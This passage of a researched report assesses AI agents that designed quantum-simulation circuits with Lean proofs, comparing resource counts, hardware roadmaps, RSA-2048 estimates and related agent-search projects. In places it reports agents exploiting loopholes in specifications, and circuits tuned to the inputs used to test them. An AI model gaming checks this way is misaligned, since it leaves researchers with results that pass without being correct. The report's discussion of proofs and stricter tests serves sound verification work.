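Closing the known loopholes doesn't show that none remain. People are likely to notice a trick that makes a circuit's resource count absurdly low, but they could miss one that reduces it by a plausible 5%.

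The specifications can also be stricter for the agents than for the baseline. The published photochemistry estimate doesn't count the error from scratch qubits that fail to return to 0. With that error included, the baseline is guaranteed only to have an error of at most about 0.041, which is four times the limit for the new circuit. The difference probably had little effect on the saving, since the number of walk steps barely depends on the accuracy.

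### The fixed form of the P450 problem

A specification also limits what agents can improve. In the P450 problem, for example, they could not change the compression, which is calculated on ordinary computers. Shirobokov and colleagues kept it fixed to measure improvements to the quantum circuit separately from improvements to the compression.

Allowing new compressions would have made the specification harder to write, because it would need a formal limit on how much a compression may change the energies. The current compression's error, 0.28 millihartree, was estimated with coupled cluster theory, which works poorly for the enzyme's doublet state. If agents only had to do well on that estimate, they might find a compression that passes but gives the wrong energies.

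### Physics, baselines and hardware

The 0.01 error limit covers the difference between the circuit and a mathematical model of the particles, and that model is itself approximate. In the photochemistry model, particles sit on a grid with points about 0.17 ångströms apart. The energy between an electron and another particle stops changing once they are closer than one grid spacing, while in a real molecule it keeps changing. Chemists would have to find out separately how much this affects the results.

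The proofs also don't cover the savings ratios. For photochemistry, Lean verifies the new circuit's resource requirements but not the baseline's, so a unit error in the baseline would make the 8.22-fold ratio misleading without invalidating the proof. Proving the baseline's requirements in Lean under the same specification would probably have exposed the mismatch.

In the proofs, logical qubits are free of errors, and a gate can act on any of them wherever they are. On a real machine, engineers have to choose an error-correcting code, arrange the logical qubits on the hardware and route operations between distant ones, all of which takes space and time. Shirobokov and colleagues want future specifications to include these steps, so that agents can design algorithms and hardware layouts together.

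### When spacetime cost misleads

Spacetime cost gives equal weight to a given percentage saving in qubits and in T gates. Measured against Google's baselines, the three simulations save very different amounts of each:

| Simulation | Fewer qubits | Fewer T gates | Lower spacetime cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 1.30× | 9.1× | 11.8× |
| Photochemistry | 1.03× | 8.0× | 8.22× |
| Cytochrome P450 | 1.44× | 1.72× | 2.49× |

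The ranking changes on a machine with few qubits but plenty of time. P450 then has the largest saving, and the photochemistry circuit is barely better than its baseline.

Shirobokov and colleagues point out that all three circuits still beat their baselines on both counts, but that doesn't show the circuits are better for machines that can run many T gates at once. The relevant measure for those machines is T depth, the number of T gates in the longest chain where each has to wait for the one before.

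With enough magic states, a circuit with 1,000 T gates can take fewer steps than one with 500. If the first circuit has its gates in 10 layers of 100, and all the gates in a layer can run together, it takes 10 steps. The second takes 500 steps if its gates all have to run one after another.

Google's resource proofs don't limit T depth. The agents also had a reason to accept greater T depth, because reusing scratch qubits saves space but often makes one operation wait for another. On a highly parallel machine, the savings could therefore be larger than those in the table or much smaller. Shirobokov and colleagues acknowledge that the number of qubits multiplied by T depth may be a better measure for such machines.

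### What other researchers say about trusting these proofs

Mathematicians have a related worry about proofs that AI translates into Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version, but the two differ. For example, one bound is weaker in the Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is true, but argue that it doesn't show the written argument is correct.

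They also describe a simpler case, in which a user asked a chatbot for a Lean version of a proof that wrongly factorised x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the resulting valid proof, even though the user's original was still wrong.

This matters less for Google, whose agents had to produce a circuit and a proof rather than confirm an existing written argument. But it does apply to the paper's plain-language explanations of how the circuits work, which Lean hasn't checked.

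Their warning about mistranslated *statements* is more relevant. In Lean, the standard function for the smallest number in a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. Lean can therefore accept a theorem about "the smallest number with this property" even when no such number exists. Similarly, if a faulty definition in a quantum specification ruled out every starting state, any circuit would satisfy a requirement about "all allowed starting states".

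Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can always tell whether a piece of mathematics has a faithful translation. That result covers all possible cases, and experts can still read five specifications carefully. But leaving the reading to AI would be unwise. Bastounis and colleagues describe a project in which Meta used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AIs doing most of the checks on meaning. Lean users soon found serious errors.

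AI-written proofs about quantum programs can go wrong in other ways too. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), who built the Lean framework *Lean-QuantumAlg*, use the example of proving that three CNOT gates can swap two qubits. An AI might prove that some circuit performs the swap, then justify the gate count by proving only that 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, without connecting that sum to the circuit. It might also count a subroutine that needs many gates as a single gate, or leave out repeated runs.

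Google's library counts gates in the same circuit that the correctness theorem describes, so the count can't come from a different circuit. It also builds circuits from nine basic gates, so agents can't lower the count by inventing a gate that performs a whole subroutine. Repeated runs are still a weak point because the P450 gate count covers only one run.

Ren and colleagues used AI agents, under human supervision, to build a Lean library for quantum programs and verify eleven of them. One program simulates a physical system by splitting its evolution into many short steps. Their theorem also bounds the error from the splitting, because a circuit could perform those steps exactly and still give a result far from the true evolution. But according to Zhang and colleagues, QEDIA doesn't prove resource bounds, which are the main point of Google's work.

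Zhang and colleagues also measured how much code a human still has to read. Their proof for a quantum attack on RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, relies on about 193,000 lines, not counting Lean's general mathematics library. A reviewer needs to read about 830 of those lines if they trust the framework, or about 4,400 if they don't. Those lines may be the hardest to judge, but the number is manageable. Google has published its library, specifications and verified circuits, so outside experts can review them in the same way.

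## When quantum computers could run these simulations

The Lean proofs assume error-free logical qubits, but someone has to build a machine that supplies them. The P450 circuit is about as large as the biggest machines announced by IBM and Google could run, and IBM expects to deliver its machine in 2033 at the earliest. The fusion and photochemistry circuits need machines well beyond any on either company's roadmap.

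### How the circuits compare with the three machine classes

| Simulation | Logical qubits | T gates per run | Nearest class | Limits for that class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytochrome P450 | 333 | 1.3 × 10⁹ | Medium-term | 500–2,000 qubits, 0.3–3 × 10⁹ T gates |
| Fusion | 4,338 | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | Application-scale | 5,000–20,000 qubits, 0.3–3 × 10¹¹ T gates |
| Photochemistry, 1 femtosecond | 6,033 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | Application-scale | as above |

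All three circuits are far too large for an early quantum computer, which can run circuits with a spacetime volume of up to about a million. The P450 circuit's volume is about 440,000 times that limit, and the fusion circuit's is about 460 million times.

The P450 circuit and its baseline, which has 481 qubits and 2.26 billion T gates, are both well within a medium-term machine's qubit limit and within its T-gate range. The agents made the calculation smaller, but not enough to run it on an earlier class of machine.

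The new algorithms made more of a difference for fusion. The baseline needs 9.6 × 10¹¹ T gates per run, about three times the upper limit for an application-scale machine, while the new circuit is near the middle of the range for such a machine. Photochemistry looks similar, with the count falling from 8.0 × 10¹¹ to 1.0 × 10¹¹. However, recalculating the photochemistry baseline for the 44 Å box lowers it to about 3.9 × 10¹¹, only slightly over the limit.

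### Running times

Converting gate counts into hours requires an assumption about the machine's speed. *A Denser Planar Surface Code* (Low, Huggins and colleagues, 2026) describes a common assumption for superconducting qubits. The machine checks for errors once every microsecond, and when gates run one after another, it completes a Toffoli gate every 25 of these cycles. At four T gates per Toffoli gate, that is one T gate every 6.25 microseconds.

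| Calculation | Baseline | New circuit | Reduction in time | Reduction in spacetime cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cytochrome P450, one run | 3.9 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.7× | 2.49× |
| Fusion, one average run | 69 days | 7.7 days | 9.1× | 11.8× |
| Fusion, all 500 runs in sequence | 95 years | 10.5 years | 9.1× | 11.8× |
| Photochemistry, 1 femtosecond | 58 days | 7.3 days | 8.0× | 8.22× |

The times fall by less than the headline ratios because those ratios also include the saving in qubits.

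These times are probably optimistic. The conversion assumes that T gates come in groups of four that make up a Toffoli gate. A T gate outside such a group may take as long as a Toffoli gate, so the real times could be up to about four times longer. Koh and colleagues' estimate of 0.87 days for an earlier P450 circuit implies a rate about six times slower than the one used here.

The 500 fusion runs are independent, so ten machines could finish them in about a year. A long photochemistry run can't be split across machines, because each walk step starts from the state the previous step produced. At this speed, following the molecule for 100 femtoseconds would take about two years of unbroken computation, and chemists would need around 100 such runs. The longest fusion runs would also have to go two weeks without an uncorrected error.

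### From logical to physical qubits

Superconducting machines usually protect their qubits with the surface code, which arranges physical qubits in a flat grid where each one interacts only with its neighbours. The code stores each logical qubit in a square patch of the grid. The patch's "distance", d, is roughly the number of physical errors it takes to corrupt the logical qubit undetected. A patch of distance d contains about 2d² physical qubits.

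In simulations by Low and colleagues where one in a thousand physical operations fails, increasing the code distance d by one makes a logical error about 3.5 times less likely. They describe this failure rate as representing hardware in the middle to far future. At a distance of 25, each patch takes 1,250 physical qubits.

The machine also needs empty space to connect distant patches, and areas called factories that prepare magic states. In a simple estimate for FeMoco, Low and colleagues allow 1.5 patches per logical qubit and 15 patches per factory. One factory produces the magic state for a Toffoli gate about every 127 cycles, so a machine that uses one every 25 cycles needs about five factories. For the P450 circuit, this gives

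333 × 1.5 + 5 × 15 ≈ 575 patches.

If a run may fail at most 10% of the time, a distance of 23 is enough, and the machine needs

575 × 2 × 23² ≈ 610,000 physical qubits.

The same method gives rough figures for all three simulations:

| Simulation | Physical qubits, baseline | Physical qubits, new circuit | Distance, new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cytochrome P450 | 0.92 million | 0.61 million | 23 |
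| Fusion, average run | 15.4 million | 10.3 million | 28 |
| Photochemistry, 1 femtosecond | 16.9 million | 15.3 million | 29 |

Using fewer T gates also reduces the number of physical qubits needed. A shorter run has less time for errors, so each logical qubit can use a smaller patch of physical qubits. For the fusion simulation, the required code distance falls from 30 to 28. The number of physical qubits falls by a third, although the number of logical qubits falls by less than a quarter.

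### Parallel gates and slower hardware

The five factories would take up about 1% of the patches on the fusion machine. Building 50 instead would make the machine about 10% larger, and it could run ten times as many gates in the same time if enough of the circuit's gates didn't have to wait for one another. An average fusion run would then take less than a day, and all 500 runs would take about a year.

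Parts of the fusion circuit look suitable for running in parallel. For example, it applies a separate Fourier transform to each of the 218 electrons, and in principle these could run at the same time. But the agents saved qubits by making every subroutine share the same 213 workspace qubits, so a parallel version would need more workspace. Nobody can calculate the speed-up yet, because Google's proofs don't give an upper bound on T depth.

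Extra factories don't help with gates that have to run in order. Many gates depend on the corrected result of an earlier measurement, and Low and colleagues assume that the control system takes 10 microseconds to provide it. A chain of such gates can therefore run at most about one gate every 10 microseconds, which for Toffoli gates is only 2.5 times faster than the rate assumed above.

Better physical qubits would make the computer smaller and faster. Low and colleagues estimate that an error rate of one in ten thousand would allow patches with half the code distance, which need a quarter of the physical qubits. Large table lookups would also take about half as long.

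Other kinds of hardware are much slower. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), a design study for breaking encryption, uses a cycle of one millisecond for trapped-ion machines, a thousand times longer than the cycle assumed here. At the same number of cycles per gate, the P450 calculation would take about 95 days and an average fusion run about 21 years. The study also mentions millisecond cycles for neutral atoms, which QuEra uses as qubits. Google began work on neutral atoms in March, alongside its superconducting machines (Neven, *Building superconducting and neutral atom quantum computers*, 2026).

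Parallel designs can recover part of the lost time. *The Pinnacle Architecture* gives about eight hours to break an RSA-2048 key with a million fast-cycle physical qubits and less than three months with the same number of trapped-ion qubits, which is at most about 270 times longer. The trapped-ion figure assumes a physical error rate ten times lower, so the two times aren't fully comparable.

### How denser layouts add to the savings

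Low and colleagues found a way to store up to 4.5 times as many idle logical qubits in the same area as ordinary patches, still using only connections between neighbours. They first merge patches so that many logical qubits share one region, which almost doubles the density. They then arrange these qubits in columns and regularly measure a joint property of each column. This check catches errors that the basic code misses, so the qubits can have a smaller code distance.

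The drawback of this "cold storage" is slow access, because the machine has to move a qubit into an ordinary patch before using it. Calculations of molecular energies can tolerate the delay because each walk step uses the stored electron data only a few times, and most of its gates look up numbers and rotate orbitals. In the smallest layout, fetching the stored qubits adds about an hour to a run that takes days to months.

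For the version of FeMoco with 54 orbitals, Low and colleagues give several combinations of size and time:

| Design | Physical qubits | Running time | Million qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 3.2 million | 3 hours | 8.6 |
| Smallest | 89,000 | under a month | 60 |
| Small | 200,000 | under a day | 4.5 |
| Least qubits × time | 1.1 million | 1.1 hours | 1.3 |
| Fast | 2.0 million | 48 minutes | 1.6 |

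The smallest design needs 36 times fewer qubits than the earlier one, but it runs for so much longer that it uses seven times as many qubit-hours. The design with 1.1 million qubits is both smaller and faster than the earlier one. Low and colleagues report similar results for P450. Since P450 has 58 orbitals instead of 54, the smallest machine for simulating it would probably need around 100,000 physical qubits, compared with 610,000 for the simple layout above.

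Savings from layouts and algorithms multiply if they are independent. If a layout halves the physical qubits per logical qubit and a new algorithm halves the logical qubits, the machine needs a quarter as many physical qubits. For P450, the savings are only partly independent. Google's baseline already includes some of the circuit changes from Low and colleagues' paper. Most of the qubits the agents then saved were used to hold rotation angles, and the smallest layouts already store only a few angle bits at a time. Multiplying 36 by 2.49 would therefore count some of the same improvement twice.

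Shirobokov and colleagues also leave Clifford gates out of the spacetime cost. These gates need space and time on a surface-code machine, and the agents' one-hot register for P450 relies on them heavily. In Low and colleagues' designs with the fewest qubit-hours, table lookups full of Clifford gates that act on many qubits contribute about as much as producing the magic states. It would take a full layout of the agents' circuit to know how much of the 2.49-fold saving remains once these gates are counted.

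Cold storage would also suit the fusion circuit less well, because the circuit transforms every electron in every walk step and so needs almost all its 3,948 stored qubits each time. Moving a pair of qubits in and out takes about 180 cycles, so moving all of them once would take around 355,000 cycles, compared with about 880,000 for the gates in a whole step. The qubits would have to move twice, once to transform the electrons and once to transform them back, so the delays could nearly double the running time unless the machine moved qubits and ran gates at the same time.

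Low and colleagues are cautious about the exact numbers. They did much of the layout by hand and tested their codes only up to a distance of 18, while the calculations need distances of 20 to 27. They also assumed an ideal program for interpreting the extra column checks.

### What companies have planned and demonstrated

| Planned machine | Date | Logical qubits | Length of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
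| QuEra Libra | 2028 | over 256 | about a million operations |
| IBM Starling | 2029 | 200 | 100 million gates |
| IBM Blue Jay | 2033 or later | 2,000 | 1 billion gates |
| Google, sixth milestone | no date | not stated (1 million physical) | one error per 10¹³ logical steps |

IBM's roadmap is the easiest to compare with Google's circuits because it gives the number of both logical qubits and gates. When IBM (2025) announced Starling and Blue Jay, it suggested that such machines could speed up work in fields such as drug development. Starling is too small for P450, which needs 1.7 times as many qubits and 13 times as many gates. Blue Jay would have plenty of qubits, but its one billion gates would fall slightly short of the 1.31 billion P450 needs.

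Blue Jay is therefore probably the first machine on IBM's roadmap that could run the P450 circuit. This is an inference from the published numbers, and it depends on what IBM counts as a gate. If IBM counts Toffoli gates, the circuit would fit, because its T gates are equivalent to about 330 million Toffoli gates. Counting Clifford gates as well as T gates would put the circuit further over the limit than counting T gates alone.

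If the limit means an average of one error per billion gates, and only T gates count, the agents' new circuit would finish without an error about 27% of the time, compared with about 10% for the baseline. Researchers would need about four attempts on average instead of ten.

Better algorithms might bring the date forward. The estimated number of T gates needed for P450 fell about 24-fold between 2022 and 2026, and another 13-fold reduction would bring the circuit within Starling's limit. But the circuit would also have to fit in 200 qubits, and the known ways to use fewer qubits need more gates. Low and colleagues' method for this type of calculation needs only 20 to 30 qubits besides those that store the electrons, or about 140 in total for P450, but the computation would take much longer.

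IBM's intermediate machines test one part of the design at a time. According to The Quantum Insider's *Engineering Fault Tolerance* (2025), Loon (2025) is meant to test links between distant qubits on a chip, and Kookaburra (2026) is meant to combine memory and logic in one fault-tolerant module. Cockatoo would connect such modules in 2027. IBM also expects its Nighthawk machines to run up to 15,000 gates on 1,080 qubits in 2028, but simulating P450 takes nearly 90,000 times as many gates.

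Google's quantum computing roadmap has six milestones. Google's *Our quantum hardware* says the company reached the first in 2019, with a calculation beyond ordinary computers, and the second in 2023, with a prototype of error correction. In 2024, its Willow chip showed error correction "below threshold", where making a patch of qubits larger reduces its error rate. The next goal is a single long-lived logical qubit, which Google Quantum AI's *Our quantum computing roadmap* defines as one that can perform a million steps with less than one error.

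The later milestones are in Google Quantum AI's *Roadmap to a large error-corrected quantum computer*, a chart from 2024. The fifth has 100,000 physical qubits and a logical error rate of 10⁻⁸, and the sixth has a million and a rate of 10⁻¹³. Multiplying an error rate by a circuit's spacetime cost gives a rough idea of how many errors to expect in a run:

- P450 at the fifth milestone: 4.37 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 4,400 errors
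- P450 at the sixth milestone: 4.37 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 0.04 errors
- Fusion at the sixth milestone: 4.59 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 46 errors

The P450 simulation would therefore first fit at the sixth milestone, which also has more physical qubits (one million) than the simple layout needs. The fusion simulation would have too many errors and would need about ten times as many physical qubits.

The chart gives no date for the sixth milestone. In 2021, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described a machine with a thousand logical qubits made from a million physical ones, and Data Center Dynamics' *Google opens quantum computer data center* reported a target of 2029. Google's current goal, one long-lived logical qubit, is far short of that machine.

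QuEra's Libra is due first, but its million operations are far too few for any of the three simulations. Quantinuum and PsiQuantum are also working towards large fault-tolerant machines, so IBM may not be the first to run a calculation like the P450 simulation.

### How estimates for breaking RSA-2048 fell

A quantum computer could break RSA-2048 encryption by finding the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number. Researchers have improved the method for decades, so it is a useful guide to how much improving algorithms can achieve before the hardware exists.

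*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that the task would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). The number of logical qubits fell from about 6,200 to 1,399, partly because of a method that splits the arithmetic into smaller pieces. Denser storage and less wasteful preparation of magic states also helped reduce the number of physical qubits.

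Much of that 20-fold reduction came from accepting a longer run. The number of Toffoli gates rose from 2.7 billion to 6.5 billion, and *The Pinnacle Architecture* puts the running time at about five days with a million qubits, up from eight hours. The estimate in qubit-hours fell only from 160 million to about 120 million.

Later estimates fall faster, but several assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* uses codes that store more logical qubits in the same number of physical ones but need links between distant qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) assumes a type of qubit that rarely suffers one of the two main kinds of error. In November, *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) kept Gidney's assumptions about the surface code and shortened the calculation itself.

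| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Million qubit-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | about 5 days | about 120 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, fast version | 1 million | 8 hours | 8 |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, small version | under 100,000 | about a month | about 70 |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 1.7 |
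| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* | 1 million | 2.66 days | 64 |

The lowest figure depends heavily on how well cat qubits work. If their rarer error happened about once an hour, the machine would need another layer of protection and about 45,000 qubits.

Google's spacetime cost measure separates improvements in the algorithm from changes in hardware. If each Toffoli gate counts as four T gates, the spacetime cost of breaking RSA-2048 was about 6.7 × 10¹³ in 2019 and 3.6 × 10¹³ in 2025. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* lowers it to about 9.2 × 10¹², using 2,358 logical qubits and 0.98 billion Toffoli gates. This seven-fold reduction over seven years is slightly smaller than the agents' headline figures for photochemistry and fusion, but many more people had already worked on factoring, so there was probably less left to improve. Language models have started to contribute to factoring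 too. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used them to search for complete factoring circuits.

By the same measure, the P450 circuit needs about one-twentieth of the resources required to break RSA-2048. A machine large enough to break RSA-2048 could therefore run the P450 circuit easily, but it would be too small for the fusion circuit.

The fusion and photochemistry estimates may not fall in the same way. Gidney could cut the logical qubits more than fourfold because most of them held intermediate results. In contrast, 91% of the qubits in Google's fusion circuit and 93% in the photochemistry circuit represent the particles, so further savings will have to come mainly from fewer gates, denser storage or a more compact description of the particles.

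Choosing a smaller problem might help more. The 28-electron system that Rubin and colleagues suggested as a benchmark for fusion would take roughly a hundredth of the gates, or about 10¹⁰ T gates per run with the baseline method. If the agents' nine-fold saving also applied to this system, that would fall to about a billion, close to the number of gates IBM plans for Blue Jay. But the saving might well be smaller, because the agents' main trick works best with many electrons.

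## What quantum computing researchers have said

Google's researchers expect algorithms that need fewer resources to bring useful quantum computing closer, but they don't expect the first error-corrected machines to run the paper's three simulations. No named researcher outside Google seems to have published an assessment of the paper. But several groups have published similar work since October, and their methods of checking circuits are a useful comparison.

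### What Google's researchers expect

Shirobokov and colleagues write that their simulations "still demand far more resources" than the first fault-tolerant computers are projected to have. They add that reaching early hardware will take "further orders-of-magnitude improvements".

The agents would have to repeat their 2.49-fold reduction about 14 more times to bring the P450 circuit's spacetime cost down to a million. The circuit still wouldn't fit on a machine with 100 logical qubits, because recording where the electrons are takes 116. An early machine would need a smaller problem or a more compact way of storing this one.

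The same paper opens with the more hopeful claim that how soon breakthrough scientific problems can be solved depends as much on better algorithms as on better hardware. In the abstract, Shirobokov and colleagues describe their approach as "shortening the path to practical quantum computation". They hope that savings that once took experts years of separate work will now build on one another while engineers make the machines larger.

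They also expect researchers' work to change. People would choose the problems, write the specifications and interpret the finished circuits, while agents would do most of the searching and proving. This fits how the project ran, although the researchers also had to repair specifications when agents found loopholes.

### Eight circuit tasks for Claude

The closest parallel is the October project by Gu and colleagues, from Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra. Its eight tasks came from numerical computation, chemistry, optimisation, quantum simulation and number theory. The tasks, such as lookup tables, arithmetic and decoding routines, were building blocks of larger algorithms.

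The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, describes how the search worked. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 a description of each task, and the model wrote Python programs that built circuits. A separate evaluator program ran each circuit on sample inputs and checked the answer, the sign of the quantum state, and whether the scratch qubits were clean. It sent back the errors and a score, and the model tried again. The search followed several approaches at once and kept the promising ones.

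The score was the number of Toffoli gates multiplied by the number of qubits in use at once, which is very close to Google's spacetime cost. One task, adding two points on an elliptic curve, took about 53 hours. 林 reports that, according to Anthropic, the human contribution included the opening instructions and occasional requests to explore more widely.

The search improved on the published designs for seven tasks and produced a new design for the eighth, modular inversion. This is a kind of division for numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Adding points on an elliptic curve requires modular inversion, so it matters for estimates of how soon quantum computers could break some widely used encryption.

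A classical algorithm called divsteps finds such inverses by repeatedly combining two numbers and halving the result. What each step does depends on the numbers it starts with. A classical program can discard the record of which choice it made, but a quantum circuit can't, because it has to be reversible. Suppose a simplified step halves even numbers, and subtracts 7 from odd numbers before halving them. A result of 3 could have come from either 6 or 13, and the circuit needs some way to distinguish them. Recording every choice would take a lot of qubits.

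Claude's design works out some of the earlier choices from the numbers left at the end. This also takes gates, so the circuit recovers the choices that need few gates and records the others. Recording more choices takes more qubits and recovering more takes more gates, so designers can choose from a range of circuits. Gu and colleagues say divsteps had been impractical for reversible arithmetic before this design.

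The eighth result is arguably the most interesting of the set because the search changed the structure of the calculation. Google's agents made a similar change in the fusion problem by moving the electrons to a grid of positions and using the exclusion principle.

### Anthropic's wording and Google's

Anthropic drew a bolder conclusion from its circuits than Google did. It said in its announcement that the improvements substantially reduce the resources needed for useful applications, so practical quantum computers "could arrive sooner than previously anticipated".

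A better circuit lets a smaller computer do a given task, but it doesn't make any computer become available sooner. Whether it brings the first useful calculation forward depends on two other things.

One question is how much of the whole algorithm the improved circuit makes up. Gu and colleagues argue that a small set of building blocks accounts for most of the computation in many practical problems, which is a good reason to work on them. But, as with the arcsine routine, even a huge improvement to one building block reduces an algorithm's total computation only slightly when most of it happens in other parts.

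The other question is whether the reduction in resources would let the calculation run on an earlier machine. Google's P450 circuit needs 2.49 times fewer resources than its baseline but still requires the same class of machine. A larger reduction for a building block could easily leave the required class of machine unchanged too.

Google's evidence is better suited to a claim about timing, because three of its circuits simulate whole physical systems and their sizes can be compared directly with projected machines. That comparison also makes the remaining gap obvious. Anthropic's evidence is about components, which leaves more room for optimism. Both sets of circuits support the modest claim that useful calculations will need smaller machines than people thought, but not a particular date. The phrases "could arrive sooner" and "shortening the path" seem to differ mostly in emphasis.

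Google has proofs that its circuits are correct, while the evaluator for Claude's circuits relied on tests. 林 notes that some of the evaluator's tasks allowed a small number of failures.

### What a passed test is worth

Google's quantum group has also used tests. In October, Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) set three tasks for a public competition with $150,000 in prizes in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*. Five of the six authors also worked on Google's November paper, and the sixth, Craig Gidney, made the RSA-2048 estimates.

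The tasks are a calculation of 1/√x for fusion simulations, a decoding routine for an optimisation algorithm, and the table lookups and rotations used to simulate molecules. Khattar and colleagues say their own AI agents have already beaten the published designs, and they expect there are more improvements to find. They have published a digital fingerprint of their best solution to each task and will release the solutions when the competition ends.

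The model for this was an earlier contest, ecdsa.fail, on circuits for attacking the encryption that protects some cryptocurrencies. Over 100 people took part, most with no background in quantum computing. Using AI coding agents, they cut the number of Toffoli gates roughly in half. So this kind of search doesn't require a large laboratory if someone has written a fast and reliable test.

Khattar and colleagues' test runs a circuit on thousands of random inputs. To stop anyone from tailoring a circuit to the test, the program derives the inputs from a fingerprint of the circuit file and a secret value, so changing one gate changes all of them. A circuit that fails on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing 10,240 such tests.

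Rare failures are harder to exclude. A circuit that fails on one input in 100,000 would pass all 10,240 tests about 90% of the time. For a single use this may not matter. Khattar and colleagues prove that if a circuit fails on a share ε of its inputs, its output state is at most

2√ε

away from the correct one, as long as the test inputs are distributed like those in the real algorithm. With ε = 0.00001, the distance is about 0.006.

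But a simulation repeats its main subroutines over and over. Google's fusion circuit takes about 747,000 walk steps, and in the worst case the errors add up. To guarantee a total error of 0.01 from this formula alone, a subroutine used once per step could fail on at most

(0.01 / (2 × 747,000))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁷

of its inputs. Confirming that at Khattar and colleagues' level of confidence would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ random tests without a failure. Real errors would probably add up more slowly, and a designer can test every input if there are few enough of them, as with the arcsine routine. Still, the calculation shows why proof is so valuable for a long simulation.

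Crichigno, of the quantum software company Phasecraft, and Flammia, of Phasecraft and Virginia Tech, are more worried about random tests. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026), they point out that some approximate circuits in ecdsa.fail had been tuned to the inputs used to test them. Their own method accepts only exact checks, and researchers must verify the checking program before any agent starts work.

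They tried it on three problems:

- **Encoding electrons in qubits.** Swapping two electrons flips the sign of their quantum state, which doesn't happen with qubits, so a simulation needs a code that keeps track of the signs. The agents looked for codes in which each term of the simulation involves fewer qubits.
- **Arranging qubits on a chip.** Many chips only allow gates between neighbouring qubits, so a program has to swap qubits into place. The agents looked for arrangements that need fewer swaps.
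- **Building small circuits.** The agents looked for circuits of up to eight qubits that need fewer CNOT gates, which flip one qubit if another is 1.

The best results reduced these requirements by 37%, 73% and up to 66% at the largest sizes. The 37% reduction was for a grid of 225 sites, which needs far too many qubits for an ordinary computer to simulate in general. But checking such a code only requires a simple calculation on each of the 101,025 pairs among its 450 operators.

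Google's measure wouldn't include these savings because it doesn't count Clifford gates, such as swaps and CNOTs. But those gates are a large source of errors on today's machines without error correction. This work therefore helps with near-term hardware, while Google's helps with later, error-corrected machines.

Crichigno and Flammia's most useful finding may be that the checking programs and baselines were often wrong. The first program for the encoding problem left out parts of the physics, which Crichigno and Flammia noticed only when they tried to reproduce published figures. One paper had also overstated the lowest total for the standard code on a grid of nine sites, giving 237 when a search through all 362,880 possible orderings found 201. In the circuit problem, an early version of the checker would have accepted circuits that skipped their clean-up and so used half the resources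 they should have.

The percentages also depend on what the results are compared with. The agents reached a total of 10,749, which is 37% below the oldest standard code's 17,025 but only 11% below the best standard code's 12,020. In the layout problem, a simple rule beat the published design on every example before any agent took part. Crichigno and Flammia recorded this so that nobody would read too much into the 73%.

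Google, too, would have done well to reproduce published results before starting the search, since this would probably have exposed the apparent unit mismatch in the photochemistry baseline.

Crichigno and Flammia also object to scores that combine several resource counts into one number, because agents can then trade one resource for another. They list each resource separately. This is a reasonable criticism of the product of qubits and gates that Google and Gu and colleagues use.

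In December, a fourth group addressed a part of the problem that Google had left out. In *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits*, Lahiri and Marquardt (2026) had an agent design circuits that work directly on error-corrected information, such as those that prepare a logical qubit or move it from one error-correcting code to another. People have mostly designed these circuits by hand, one case at a time. A checking program exhaustively tests whether each circuit is fault-tolerant. Shirobokov and colleagues want to extend their own specifications to error-correcting codes, so the two lines of work may eventually overlap.

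| Work | What the agents designed | How a program checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Eight building blocks | Tests on sample inputs, with a few failures allowed in some tasks |
| Khattar and colleagues | Three building blocks | Random tests, with a limit on the failure rate |
| Crichigno and Flammia | Codes, layouts and small circuits | Exact checks |
| Lahiri and Marquardt | Circuits on error-corrected qubits | Exhaustive check of fault tolerance |
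| Shirobokov and colleagues | Three simulations, arcsine and search | Proof in Lean |

### Who has a stake in the results

Almost everyone who has published on these results sells something that the results make more appealing. Google builds quantum computers and sells access to Gemini, and its paper's 25 authors all worked at Google or were consultants on assignment there. Algorithms that need fewer resources make Google's hardware programme look closer to paying off, and the agents' results help promote Gemini.

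Andi Gu, the lead author of the study from Anthropic, which sells Claude, did the work as part of an Anthropic fellowship. Alek Kemeny is a physicist at Anthropic. Mikhail Lukin is affiliated with Harvard and QuEra, which builds quantum computers. Susanne Yelin, of Harvard, is the only one of the four who lists no link to a company.

QuEra and Anthropic had worked together before. In August, QuEra (2026) announced that Claude had developed the control logic for the lasers in one of its machines, and that it could restore the laser system in seconds, while an expert needs minutes. On the day of Google's announcement in November, QuEra (2026) said it was a partner in a $12 million project, led by Harvard and funded by the US Department of Energy, to use AI to design error correction.

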